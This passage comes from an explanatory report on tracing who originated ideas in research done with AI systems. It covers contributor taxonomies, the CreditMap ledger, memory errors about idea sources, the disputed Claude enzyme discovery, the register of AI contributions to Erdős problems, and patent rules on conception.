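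The team could tell from the logs exactly when the agents made these choices, but not why. Some members blamed a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or an early fixation on one approach. They disagreed even though they had the raw model calls, which is far more than most provenance records would contain.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and found more realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better. The original authors had spent months on their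 papers and used far more computing power.

The experiment measured what agents achieved once people had handed them the question, but not how much time they would have saved the original authors if those authors had kept control of the hypotheses and delegated only the engineering.

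## CreditMap and the difficulty of recording where an idea came from

Kirgis and colleagues divided their work with AI systems in advance, but researchers rarely do this. More often, an idea comes up partway through a conversation and nobody records how it arose.

In the 40-run ablation, the models trained without the researcher's cap do slightly better at the lowest learning rate than the models trained with it. She describes this to an AI chat system, which replies that the cap slows learning, so the capped models need longer training. She disagrees, answering that if the cap slowed all learning, the capped models would lag on documents of every length. She breaks the results down by length and finds that they lag only on long documents. She then realizes that her cap, which tightens as documents get longer, is unnecessary at such a low learning rate, because long documents no longer make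 the model's error jump. It only limits what the model learns from them. When she loosens the cap at low learning rates, the gap disappears.

Crediting the idea to the researcher alone would omit the AI system's part in it. She was right to look at document length, but she did so only because she wanted to refute the system's wrong answer. Without that answer, she might have looked there anyway within the hour, or she might have dismissed the whole result as a fluke.

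### What CRediT leaves out

Many journals ask authors to use CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, to describe who did what. It has 14 roles, such as "methodology", "investigation" and "data curation", and became an American national standard in 2022. Ideas belong under "conceptualization", which *CRediT role descriptors*, from the American standards body NISO, defines as "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims".

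This definition covers having an idea, turning it into a goal and changing the goal later. If one person proposes a hypothesis, a second narrows it and a third persuades the team to drop it, all three could claim "conceptualization", and a reader could not tell who did what. CRediT also attaches each role to a person and a whole paper, with no dates or links to particular ideas. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, explains that authors may add a degree of contribution (lead, equal or supporting), but this doesn't show what each person proposed or rejected.

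The researcher's conversation fits the roles badly. Her explanation is conceptualization, and breaking down the results by length is probably formal analysis, although both were part of the same thought. The AI system has no role because CRediT was designed for human contributors, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out. Even if an AI system could hold a role, the label "conceptualization" would not show whether an explanation was right or wrong.

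CRediT causes problems even when all the contributors are people. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) examines how researchers on human-computer interaction use such statements, and some of them called the roles too broad. CRediT has no role for design or for feedback on a design, so many participants had to report such work under "software" or "resources". The paper suggests adapting the roles to the field, adding levels of contribution and leaving room for free-form notes. The notes would probably help most with ideas, because researchers could use them to record who answered whom, which a list of roles doesn't show. CRediT was never meant as a history of a project, though, and NISO states that it is not designed to determine authorship.

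Disclosure rules for AI are often even cruder. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi complains that journals and conferences reduce AI use to a single checkbox, so a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator require the same disclosure. He proposes four levels: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. An assistant suggests options and a person decides, while a collaborator generates hypotheses and a person validates them. He thinks the boundary between these two matters most, because above it a paper would need a structured statement of what the AI contributed. The researcher's conversation is hard to place on either side of that boundary, because the AI system generated a hypothesis that failed, and the scheme doesn't specify whether a useful failure counts.

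### How a contribution ledger works

Bansal and Gangwani, in *CreditMap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, propose recording contributions as they happen. (The word had an earlier use. *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (2014) proposed a "creditmap" that would divide credit for a publication among everyone and everything that led to it.) Their system has four parts:

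- Nine AI-specific contribution roles extend the W3C PROV vocabulary. The roles are compatible with CRediT.
- A schema fixes the layout of each record. It uses JSON-LD, a text format that lets programs follow links from one item to another.
- An *append-only hash chain* protects the order of the records. Each new entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.
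- A toolkit in the programming language Python intercepts requests to language models and captures the exchange automatically.

An invented ledger for the researcher's conversation, with made-up names for the actions, might look like this:

| Entry | Contributor | Action | Subject | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Raised | Why do uncapped models do better at the lowest learning rate? | |
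| 2 | AI system | Proposed | Explanation A: the cap slows all learning | 1 |
| 3 | Researcher | Rejected | Explanation A | 2 |
| 4 | Researcher | Produced | Results by document length | 3 |
| 5 | Researcher | Proposed | Explanation B: the cap limits learning from long documents | 4 |

Entry 5 shows who proposed explanation B. A program can check whether an AI system played any part before that by following the last column back from entry 5 through entries 4 and 3 to entry 2. A CRediT statement doesn't include either piece of information.

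The "Action" and "Follows from" columns are the weak points. A program that intercepts requests can record the text and time of each message, but a person or another program has to interpret the messages to add labels like "rejected" and "follows from 3". Entry 4 might be missing if she made the breakdown in a spreadsheet. The hash chain would reveal that somebody later changed "rejected" to "refined", but not that the label was wrong from the start. Someone who controls the whole ledger could also alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint without detection, unless another party holds a copy of the latest one.

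It remains uncertain who influenced an idea even when every contributor is a program and every action is logged. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes AI agents that learn to find valuable hypotheses. It builds a graph that links each hypothesis to the agents that contributed to it, and accepts a link only on firm evidence, such as the original text of a proposal or an exact record of a revision. But the paper warns that the links "do not establish sole authorship". It also divides responsibility between agents by fixed fractions, which it says do not estimate how much each agent added.

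### Three studies of CreditMap

Bansal and Gangwani first tested whether their vocabulary could express more than CRediT. Across 45 logged research sessions, CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session and CRediT captured 4.7. Converting the CreditMap records to CRediT lost 3.0 distinctions per session. One distinction would be lost, for example, if "proposed" and "rejected" both became "conceptualization". This result is useful but unsurprising, since a set of roles made for AI-assisted work was likely to capture more of it than a set made for human authors. The counts also don't show whether each role went to the right contributor.

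The second study is more informative. It used 250 questions about provenance with known answers, and compared how many of them different records could answer correctly:

| Record | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% | 235 |
| Roles and a timeline | 72% | 180 |
| Roles only | 68% | 170 |
| CRediT | 18% | 45 |
| Yes/no disclosure of AI use | 0% | 0 |

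Most of the improvement comes from the roles. Replacing CRediT with CreditMap's roles gains 125 correct answers. Adding a timeline to the roles gains only 10 more, a difference that might well disappear with another set of questions. The full ledger gains another 55 over roles with a timeline. The timeline's small effect is a little surprising, since disputes about an idea often depend on who said it first, but perhaps few of the questions were about order.

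Yes/no disclosure scored zero even though it records whether the researchers used AI, so the benchmark apparently didn't include that question or gave no marks for it. The questions were about finer details, and a ledger that records those details will do well on them.

In the third study, four leading language models acted as reviewers, with a sample of 192. CreditMap raised the perceived fairness of the attribution by 3.31 standard deviations and trust by 0.55. The effects on perceived rigour, reproducibility and the overall recommendation were between 0.24 and 0.43, and Bansal and Gangwani call these exploratory until someone repeats the study with people.

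The same caution should apply to the fairness result. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 3.31 puts the average rating with CreditMap above more than 99.9% of the ratings without it. Effects of that size are rare in studies of human opinion. The models may simply have given higher ratings because a detailed account of who did what is something people usually call fair. Four models are also a poor substitute for a varied group of reviewers, however many ratings each model gives. Human reviewers may have prejudices that the models don't share, and Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people tend to give AI less credit than a human writer.

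### What known answers can show

A benchmark with known answers is a good way to test whether a record keeps the details an auditor would need, and which of its parts are worth the effort of recording. If a ledger did badly on such a test, nobody should expect it to work in a laboratory.

But somebody has to know the answers before the test begins, which favours questions about clear, recorded events. For example, "Who proposed explanation B?" is a good test question, but "Would she have thought of B without the wrong answer?" isn't, because nobody knows the answer.

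Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure how much of a project the ledger covers. Suppose software logged the events behind only 60 of 100 questions about a real project. At 94% accuracy on those 60, a reader could answer about 56 of the 100 correctly from the ledger. For some of the other 40, the ledger would give a wrong answer instead of none. For example, if a colleague had suggested explanation B over lunch the day before, entry 5 would still credit the researcher with proposing it, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the entry.

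A harder test would be to record a few projects in full, including the meetings, write questions based on the recordings, and see how many a reader could answer from the ledger alone. This would be expensive, and the participants might talk differently while being recorded, but it would measure the losses that matter most. It still couldn't provide a correct answer where participants disagree about whose idea something was.

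### Four rules for naming the origin

Even with a perfect transcript of the researcher's conversation, the laboratory would need a rule for recording a single name as the originator of explanation B, and at least four rules would be reasonable.

The simplest option is to credit whoever *first stated* the idea. Here that is the researcher, and anyone with the transcript can check. But the result depends on how precisely the idea is described, so two honest people could read the same transcript and disagree. The researcher was the first to say that the cap limits what the model learns from long documents, but the AI system was the first to say that the cap gets in the way of learning. Under that broader description, the AI system gets the credit, and its wrong explanation becomes an early, half-right version of hers.

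An idea may also have been stated elsewhere before it first appears in a transcript. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that current language models keep no record of which documents supported the text they produce, and in general cannot reconstruct one. If an AI system's answer came from a little-known paper, neither the ledger nor the system could reliably identify that paper. If asked for references, the system may well invent them.

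Scientists have long lived with a similar gap. The blog post *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) gives the example of the physicists Wolfgang Pauli and Chen-Ning Yang. Pauli seems to have had a theory first and done most of the key calculations, but he didn't publish because the theory didn't appear to describe the real world. Yang did publish, and there is evidence that he had read a letter from Pauli about it. Yang's claim prevailed because academic credit has mostly gone to whoever publishes first. A ledger of who stated an idea first would have favoured Pauli if he had logged his letters.

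A second approach is to credit whoever took the *last step* without which nobody would have reached the idea. This again credits the researcher, who broke down the results and recognised what they meant. The rule has an advantage when an AI system produces many suggestions. If the system had listed explanation B fifth out of six, without any evidence, and she had identified it by testing all six, the first-statement rule would credit the system. The last-step rule would credit her, which many scientists would probably prefer.

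But a transcript can't show which steps were necessary, and the rule credits only the last one that was. If she would have given up on the puzzle without a wrong answer to argue with, then that answer was as necessary as the breakdown, but the rule gives it no credit.

The dialog report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* deals with this by listing every turning point, meaning each message that changed the next answer. It quotes the decisive words and describes the human and AI contributions in separate columns. It also counts how often the person corrected the AI and how often the AI corrected the person. Where the count depends on how one classifies a message, the report gives both totals. It offers no overall "AI share", because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final approval can't be measured in the same unit. This seems the right decision, though somebody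 still has to judge which messages were turning points. The method's developers haven't applied it to the worked example in their own paper, so it is hard to know how well two people using it would agree.

*Semantic similarity* is meant to replace human judgement with a calculation. Software converts each message into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and then finds the earlier message closest to the final idea. In the researcher's conversation, that message would probably be the AI system's wrong answer, since both explanations are about a cap that holds back learning. The rule would then credit the AI system with the explanation that refuted its answer.

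Similarity can also miss influence. If the AI system had blamed unlucky starting points, and she had broken down the results by length to refute that, the similarity would be low and the system would get no credit. Yet its wrong answer would have played the same part as before. Similarity shows whether two messages are about the same thing, which is often a clue to influence but a poor measure of it.

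For this reason Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, use similarity only as a first filter. Their system, CoTrace, analyzes conversations in which people and language models make something together. It extracts the requirements for the finished product, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and breaks every message into small actions. It then discards pairs of actions and requirements that have little in common. A language model judges whether each remaining action influenced the requirement directly, implicitly or not at all. In one type of implicit influence, "problem-triggered revision", one side exposes a difficulty and the other responds with a correction, which is close to what happened to the researcher. However, the filter might discard the version with unlucky starting points before the language model judges it.

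Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping the goals, depending on the task, while the models contributed more to the detailed requirements than to the overall direction. In a smaller study with ten people who planned trips, indirect influence made up 25.3% of the influential messages when the partner was an AI system and 14.8% when it was another person. A rule based only on first statements would miss all of this indirect influence. These figures depend on a language model's judgement, and Kim and colleagues call the scores estimates rather than ground truth. The requirements of a travel plan are also easier to trace than an explanation for a training result.

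The remaining option is to ask the people involved. Only the researcher can say whether she already suspected the long documents before she opened the chat, since software can't recover that from the transcript. But she has something to gain from her answer, and no one else can confirm it. If she asks the AI system a month later whose idea it was, it will generate a new answer based, at best, on the same transcript.

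People also change their judgements when they see the evidence. After the ten trip planners saw CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations, they lowered their ratings of how much of the execution they had done themselves by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One said they agreed with the final outputs but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Some of the change in ratings may have come from anchoring, since the participants saw CoTrace's scores before they rated themselves again.

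Outsiders don't necessarily agree either. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used AI on an assignment. The graduate students described the AI use in broadly similar terms, but one gave the first student a score of 0 and the other left it at 100.

A ledger should therefore avoid an "originator" field. It would be more useful to record the information needed to apply each rule, including the order of the statements, the turning points and the participants' own accounts, and let readers choose the rule that suits their purpose. That would also help in public disputes over credit, where the two sides often rely on different rules without saying so.

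### How people misremember whose idea it was

The researcher's own account is most useful if she gives it soon. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for how people work out where a memory came from. According to the main theory, which Zindulka and colleagues summarise, people infer the source from qualities of the memory, such as the sights, places, feelings and mental effort they remember. If these clues are weak, people rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

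In *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, someone sincerely mistakes another person's idea for their own. Psychologists have observed it in group brainstorming. People generally remember what they produced better than what they only read, but producing material can make it harder to remember the source if someone else's material is very similar. In one experiment, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out sentences, and later misattributed a large proportion of the material. Similarly, programmers often treat copied snippets of code as their own.

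Conversations with AI systems probably make it harder to remember where an idea came from, because the AI's text is fluent and responds to what the person just wrote, and the person often rewords it immediately. Someone who discusses an idea with a colleague can at least remember the colleague's face and the room they were in, and the colleague may remember the conversation too.

The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, described in the previous section, tested this directly. Each participant produced 40 ideas and a sentence about each, using a chatbot (running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model) for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. In the memory test, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and judged the source of only those they remembered working on.

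| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| With chatbot | Person alone | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Person alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

The second row is the most worrying. People who had taken an idea from the chatbot and developed it themselves were more likely to claim it than to credit the chatbot, so they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A good deal of research with AI systems also involves people developing an AI's ideas. The third row shows the opposite error, in which people credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas because it had helped with the wording. People might therefore remember AI's part as larger or smaller than it was, depending on who did the writing.

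In the two mixed conditions, people were about as confident when they were wrong about an idea's source as when they were right. When the idea came from the chatbot and the sentence from the person, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered an idea's source in only 39% of the cases where they recognised the item. When people guessed, they tended to attribute ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot.

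These numbers probably exaggerate how much a scientist would forget. The participants had no stake in their ideas, and fewer than one in ten guessed that a memory test was coming. The second session showed only the sentences, not the original ideas, which made the idea question harder. The participants also couldn't consult their chat histories, as a researcher normally could. Nobody has run the same test on researchers and their own projects. Zindulka and colleagues tried only one delay, so it is unclear how much worse memory gets after six months.

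The experiment also excluded the hardest kind of case, an idea with no single source. When people worked with the chatbot, the software let them paste its text and delete parts of it, but not type their own. When they worked alone, it blocked pasting. Each idea therefore had one definite source, so Zindulka and colleagues could mark the answers right or wrong. An idea like explanation B, which the researcher reached by arguing with a wrong answer, couldn't have arisen in that software, and there would have been no correct answer to compare her memory with.

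### Logging at the time and what it costs

Since memory is this unreliable, it makes sense to record an idea's source the same day. Doing so takes very little computing time. Bansal and Gangwani report that CreditMap adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per event, or under 0.02% of the usual wait for a language model's reply.

The human effort is a bigger burden. If a researcher has 60 exchanges a day with AI systems and takes 15 seconds to label each one as a proposal, a correction or a rejection, she spends 15 minutes a day on labels, most of which will never matter to anyone. She will probably start clicking the first option. A language model could do the labelling instead, but its mistakes would add up. Kim and colleagues checked three stages of CoTrace by hand and found each more than 90% accurate. If each stage were exactly 90% accurate and the errors were independent, all three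 would be right for only 73% of items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That would be accurate enough to find interesting passages for a person to read, but not to settle who deserves credit for a discovery.

Privacy is a more serious objection. People use chat systems to ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, to complain and to try out ideas that turn out to be silly. Kim and colleagues think their method is most appropriate when the logs are available with the user's consent. Before a dialog report is written, the human can choose a privacy level, for example to keep out theoretical ideas from a brainstorming session. This protects unpublished work, but the omitted ideas may be the ones whose origin people later question.

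An append-only ledger makes the problem harder, because deleting a private remark breaks the chain. One solution is to put only a fingerprint of each message in the ledger and store the text separately. The researcher could later delete the text, and the ledger would still show that a message had existed at that time. If an employer insisted on keeping everything, researchers would probably use a personal account for awkward questions, and the laboratory's record would look complete but lack the most candid parts.

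Conversations that never reach a computer are also hard to record. *OmniScientist* (2025) proposes a ledger of who created, refined, proposed or approved each piece of research, and claims an unbroken chain back to every contributor. That claim depends on every activity and discussion, by people as well as AI systems, going through a central hub. AI agents can be made to work that way, but people will still talk in corridors and on the train home, where some of their best ideas come up.

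This gap introduces a bias, because exchanges with AI systems are easy to log automatically and most exchanges between people aren't. Suppose five conversations with AI systems and five with colleagues contributed to explanation B, and the ledger recorded all of the AI conversations but only one of the others. AI systems would account for five of the six recorded conversations, or 83%, when the true share was half. A laboratory that used such a ledger to measure how much AI contributed to its ideas would overestimate the contribution, and the error would grow as logging of AI use improved.

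Recording meetings would reduce the bias, but many people would object, and an AI-written summary can introduce its own errors. In work described by Northeastern University, researchers warn that when an AI system cleans up meeting notes, it may restructure the argument "in ways that redistribute credit for key ideas", which they call "contribution dissolution". For example, a summary that reads "the team noted a link with document length" omits the name that a ledger would need. Keeping the original notes alongside the summary would help.

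A laboratory could take a middle course between logging everything and relying on memory. It could save AI exchanges automatically, keep the text private unless a dispute arises, and ask researchers to record an idea's origin themselves only when the idea looks important. The researcher could also take a minute to write down her best explanation before she opens the chat. If she had written "no idea, possibly chance" that morning, the note would have been better evidence that she hadn't already worked out explanation B than anything in the transcript.

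## Disputed discoveries: an enzyme system, the Erdős problems and the patent test of conception

A dated note of what someone already knew is most useful when two parties claim the same discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses. A researcher in Copenhagen replied that his group had been studying it for four years and that he had shared the work with Claude. Mathematicians have had the same problem when AI systems solved questions thought to be open that turned out to have older answers. They keep a public register and correct it when this happens. American courts have been deciding who had an idea, and when, in patent cases for well over a century.

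### Anthropic's account of the enzyme system

A *reverse transcriptase* is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to the 20 most promising. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this kind of analysis.

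One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, it counted the repeats, examined their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. It then filed a report for the human scientists, who named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The system consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

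The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In Anthropic's laboratory, human scientists found that the array produces separate short RNA molecules during infection by a virus that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with a stretch of non-coding DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene as parts of one system. So even by the company's account, Claude originated an interpretation of something that people had partly described five years earlier.

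Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human role as "only high-level direction from our scientists". But the scientists chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, a promising family to search because many of its bacterial members work with partner proteins and non-coding RNAs. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out on his laboratory's blog that four of the technical report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Choosing a good place to search is a contribution, and a transcript that starts with the prompt would leave out the reasoning behind that choice.

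### The Copenhagen group's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of a New York Times report, adds that his group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data Anthropic says its AI found on its own. Mestre had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

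The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his view that the new finding matched his team's work. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", and not just two groups studying related proteins. He said that information about his work might have reached the model through its training or, more plausibly in his view, that the search might have involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He also said that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had.

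Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. The first claim doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The other two address his concern, but the only evidence outsiders have for them is the company's own statement. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his material.

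The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. If both groups examined the same viral DNA and experimental data, they could easily have reached the same conclusion independently. The evidence would be much stronger if the findings shared a detail that neither group could have got from the data, such as an arbitrary name, an unusual cut-off or, best of all, the same mistake.

Both sides could also be telling the truth. Mestre might have recognised the system first, and Claude might have recognised it later without any help from his work. Claude would then have originated the idea independently, but would have made fairly little difference beyond bringing publication forward by some months, because a group in Copenhagen already had the finding and would presumably have published it. Other groups were close too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford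 team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

### Which records would settle it

The dispute combines several questions, and each needs a different record.

| Question | Records that would help | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Copenhagen group have the finding first? | Dated drafts and analysis files; upload times in Mestre's Claude account | No |
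| Did his work reach the model in training? | The training data; the account's data settings; logs of what Anthropic collected | No |
| Did the agents find his work during the search? | Full transcripts, with every search and every file opened | Apparently only excerpts |
| How far did people steer the search? | Exact prompts and instructions; any earlier runs; the scientists' notes | Only in outline |

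Who was first should be the easiest question to settle. Mestre could show his drafts to an independent reviewer, who could check whether they describe the repeats and the partner gene or only the enzyme. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that no outsider can yet compare the two bodies of work. The best evidence of when he wrote the drafts may well be on Anthropic's servers, because users can't easily fake an upload time.

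Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns the moment when the unusual DNA repeats were recognised. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Anthropic has published one agent's remark that it could see the array "by eye".

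This is good evidence that no human pointed out the repeats during the session, but weaker evidence that training had no influence. A model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might also examine the DNA and remark on the repeats, but be more likely to pick out this enzyme from the thousands of others. The internal signals would respond to the repeats whether or not the model had learned from the drafts.

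A search of the training data would test this more directly. It would easily find an exact copy of a draft but could miss a paraphrase. A reviewer could also ask the model, running without internet access, about details that appear only in the drafts. Correct answers would be close to proof of a leak, but wrong answers would prove little, because models don't retain most of the details in their training data.

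How much people directed the work depends partly on what happened before the successful search. Suppose the scientists had tried ten enzyme families, rewritten the prompt after each failure and reported the tenth attempt. The final transcript would show just as much autonomy, but people would have directed much of the search between runs. There is no public evidence that this happened. A complete list of runs would rule it out.

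### The register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems

Mathematicians can usually compare two claims more easily, because a proof is a complete text that anyone with the training can check, but they still have to find the earlier claim. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many open questions, some famous and very hard, others barely studied. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,100 of them.

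In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as "open" if he didn't personally know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. This was useful, since some of the papers were obscure, but the proofs came from the people who wrote them.

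Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, helps to maintain a companion database on GitHub. It includes a public page called *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, which separates the different things that an AI system might have done. As the page stood in early 2026, its categories were broadly these:

- **Solutions generated mainly by AI.** The page divides these by what a search of the literature turned up: nothing comparable, or an earlier full or partial solution.
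- **Solutions by people and AI systems together.**
- **Literature searches**, in which an AI system found an existing result that the site had missed.
- **Formalisation**, in which an AI system translated a known proof into a language such as Lean, so that a computer could check every step.

Each entry gives the problem, the AI tools, the date and whether the result was a full solution, a partial one or a failure. One problem can appear under several headings, so a system that formalises someone else's proof gets an entry for formalisation but not for solving the problem. Commit labels and line counts cannot distinguish these two contributions.

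The page opens with a long list of caveats. A problem listed as open may already have a solution in the literature that nobody has looked for properly. The problems vary so much in difficulty that a count of solved ones means little. People also report successes far more often than failures. In January 2026 Tao estimated that AI tools succeeded on only about one or two per cent of the problems. With more than 600 still open, that would produce about 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady series of impressive announcements. Newer models have very probably raised the rate, but the bias in reporting would remain.

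Another caveat is that a proof may solve a misstated version of a problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 and checked the proof in Lean. This version was much easier than the one mathematicians cared about, because Erdős had omitted a condition in one of his statements of the problem. The Lean check could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that it solved the intended problem.

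### Problem 281, from new solution to old theorems

Problem 281 starts with an infinite list of increasing whole numbers, such as the primes. For each number in the list, we choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by that number. For example, if we choose remainder 1 for the number 2, we cross out all the odd numbers.

With primes, the choice of remainder makes no difference to how much survives. After 2, 3 and 5, the surviving share is always

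1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15, or about 27%,

and it falls towards zero as the list continues. With other lists the choice matters. Crossing out the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4 leaves half of all integers, because every multiple of 4 had already gone. Crossing out the multiples of 2 and the numbers one above a multiple of 4 leaves only a quarter.

Suppose a list eventually leaves a share of zero for every choice of remainders. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether, for any target such as 1%, one finite part of the list is enough to bring the share below that target for every choice. It might not be, because different choices could need longer and longer parts of the list, without limit.

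In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced a proof that the answer is yes. The proof used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about the long-run behaviour of systems. Tao checked it and found it sound. No one had found an earlier solution, so this looked like one of the clearest cases of an AI system solving an open Erdős problem.

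A user of the site's forum called KoishiChan then noticed that two old theorems were enough:

1. C. A. Rogers had shown that, for any finite list, crossing out the multiples (remainder 0 every time) leaves the largest possible share. The result appeared in a 1966 book.
2. Harold Davenport and Erdős himself had shown in 1936 that if crossing out the multiples of a whole list leaves a share of zero, then long enough finite parts of it leave shares as close to zero as anyone likes.
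3. Choose a finite part for which the multiples leave less than 1%. By Rogers's theorem, every other choice of remainders leaves no more than that.

The register's maintainers moved the problem out of the group with no known earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was still valid, and Tao considered it rather different from the one in the literature, so the model is unlikely to have copied a finished solution. It therefore still originated a proof. The earlier solution disproves only the claim that the answer had been out of human reach.

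It is debatable whether the literature had already solved the problem, since apparently nobody had combined the two theorems in print. A strict reader could say that KoishiChan solved it second, by an easier route. But KoishiChan's discovery lowered the estimate of the AI system's counterfactual value, because a mathematician who remembered both theorems could have finished the problem in an afternoon.

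The register handles this well because its entries are provisional and anyone can challenge them. Its main weakness is that an entry with no known predecessor becomes more credible only as people look for one and fail to find it. Nobody can complete such a search, and few people will spend a week searching the literature on a problem that no longer seems open.

### Conception and why an inventor's word isn't enough

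Courts have dealt with the same difficulty in patent law, for ideas that began in private. Until March 2013 the United States generally gave a patent to the first person to invent, even if a rival applied earlier, so courts regularly had to determine when someone had an idea. The country now favours the first inventor to file, but the applicant must still be the true inventor, and courts still decide this by asking who conceived the invention.

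*Conception* is the formation in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A research goal or a hopeful plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. *Reduction to practice* means building the invention, or performing the process, and establishing that it works for its purpose. Filing a patent application that fully describes the invention has the same legal effect.

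The suggestion "consider document length" would probably not count as conception of the new cap on training updates. A specific formula for tightening the cap as documents get longer would probably meet the test, even before anyone had trained a model with it.

Since conception happens in someone's head, an inventor could easily claim a date a few months too early when a valuable patent depends on it. Courts therefore require *corroboration*, meaning evidence beyond the inventor's testimony. They apply a "rule of reason", weighing all the relevant evidence together instead of insisting on one kind of document.

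The traditional evidence is a laboratory notebook. Scientists write in ink on numbered pages, date every entry and leave no blank spaces where they might add something later. A colleague who understands the work but didn't help to invent it then signs and dates the page. An unwitnessed notebook is weaker evidence because only the inventor vouches for it.

Even a witness's statement may not confirm an inventor's account. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), two colleagues stated that they had read and understood certain notebook pages by a certain date. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that this showed only that the pages existed by then, not that the experiments described on them had taken place. The fingerprints in a contribution ledger have the same limit, since they can protect the date of an entry without showing that the entry is true.

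### Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr

*Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994) shows that the law sharply separates having an idea from finding out whether it works. The case was about AZT, the first effective drug against HIV. A chemist had made the compound in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, so the disputed invention was its use against AIDS.

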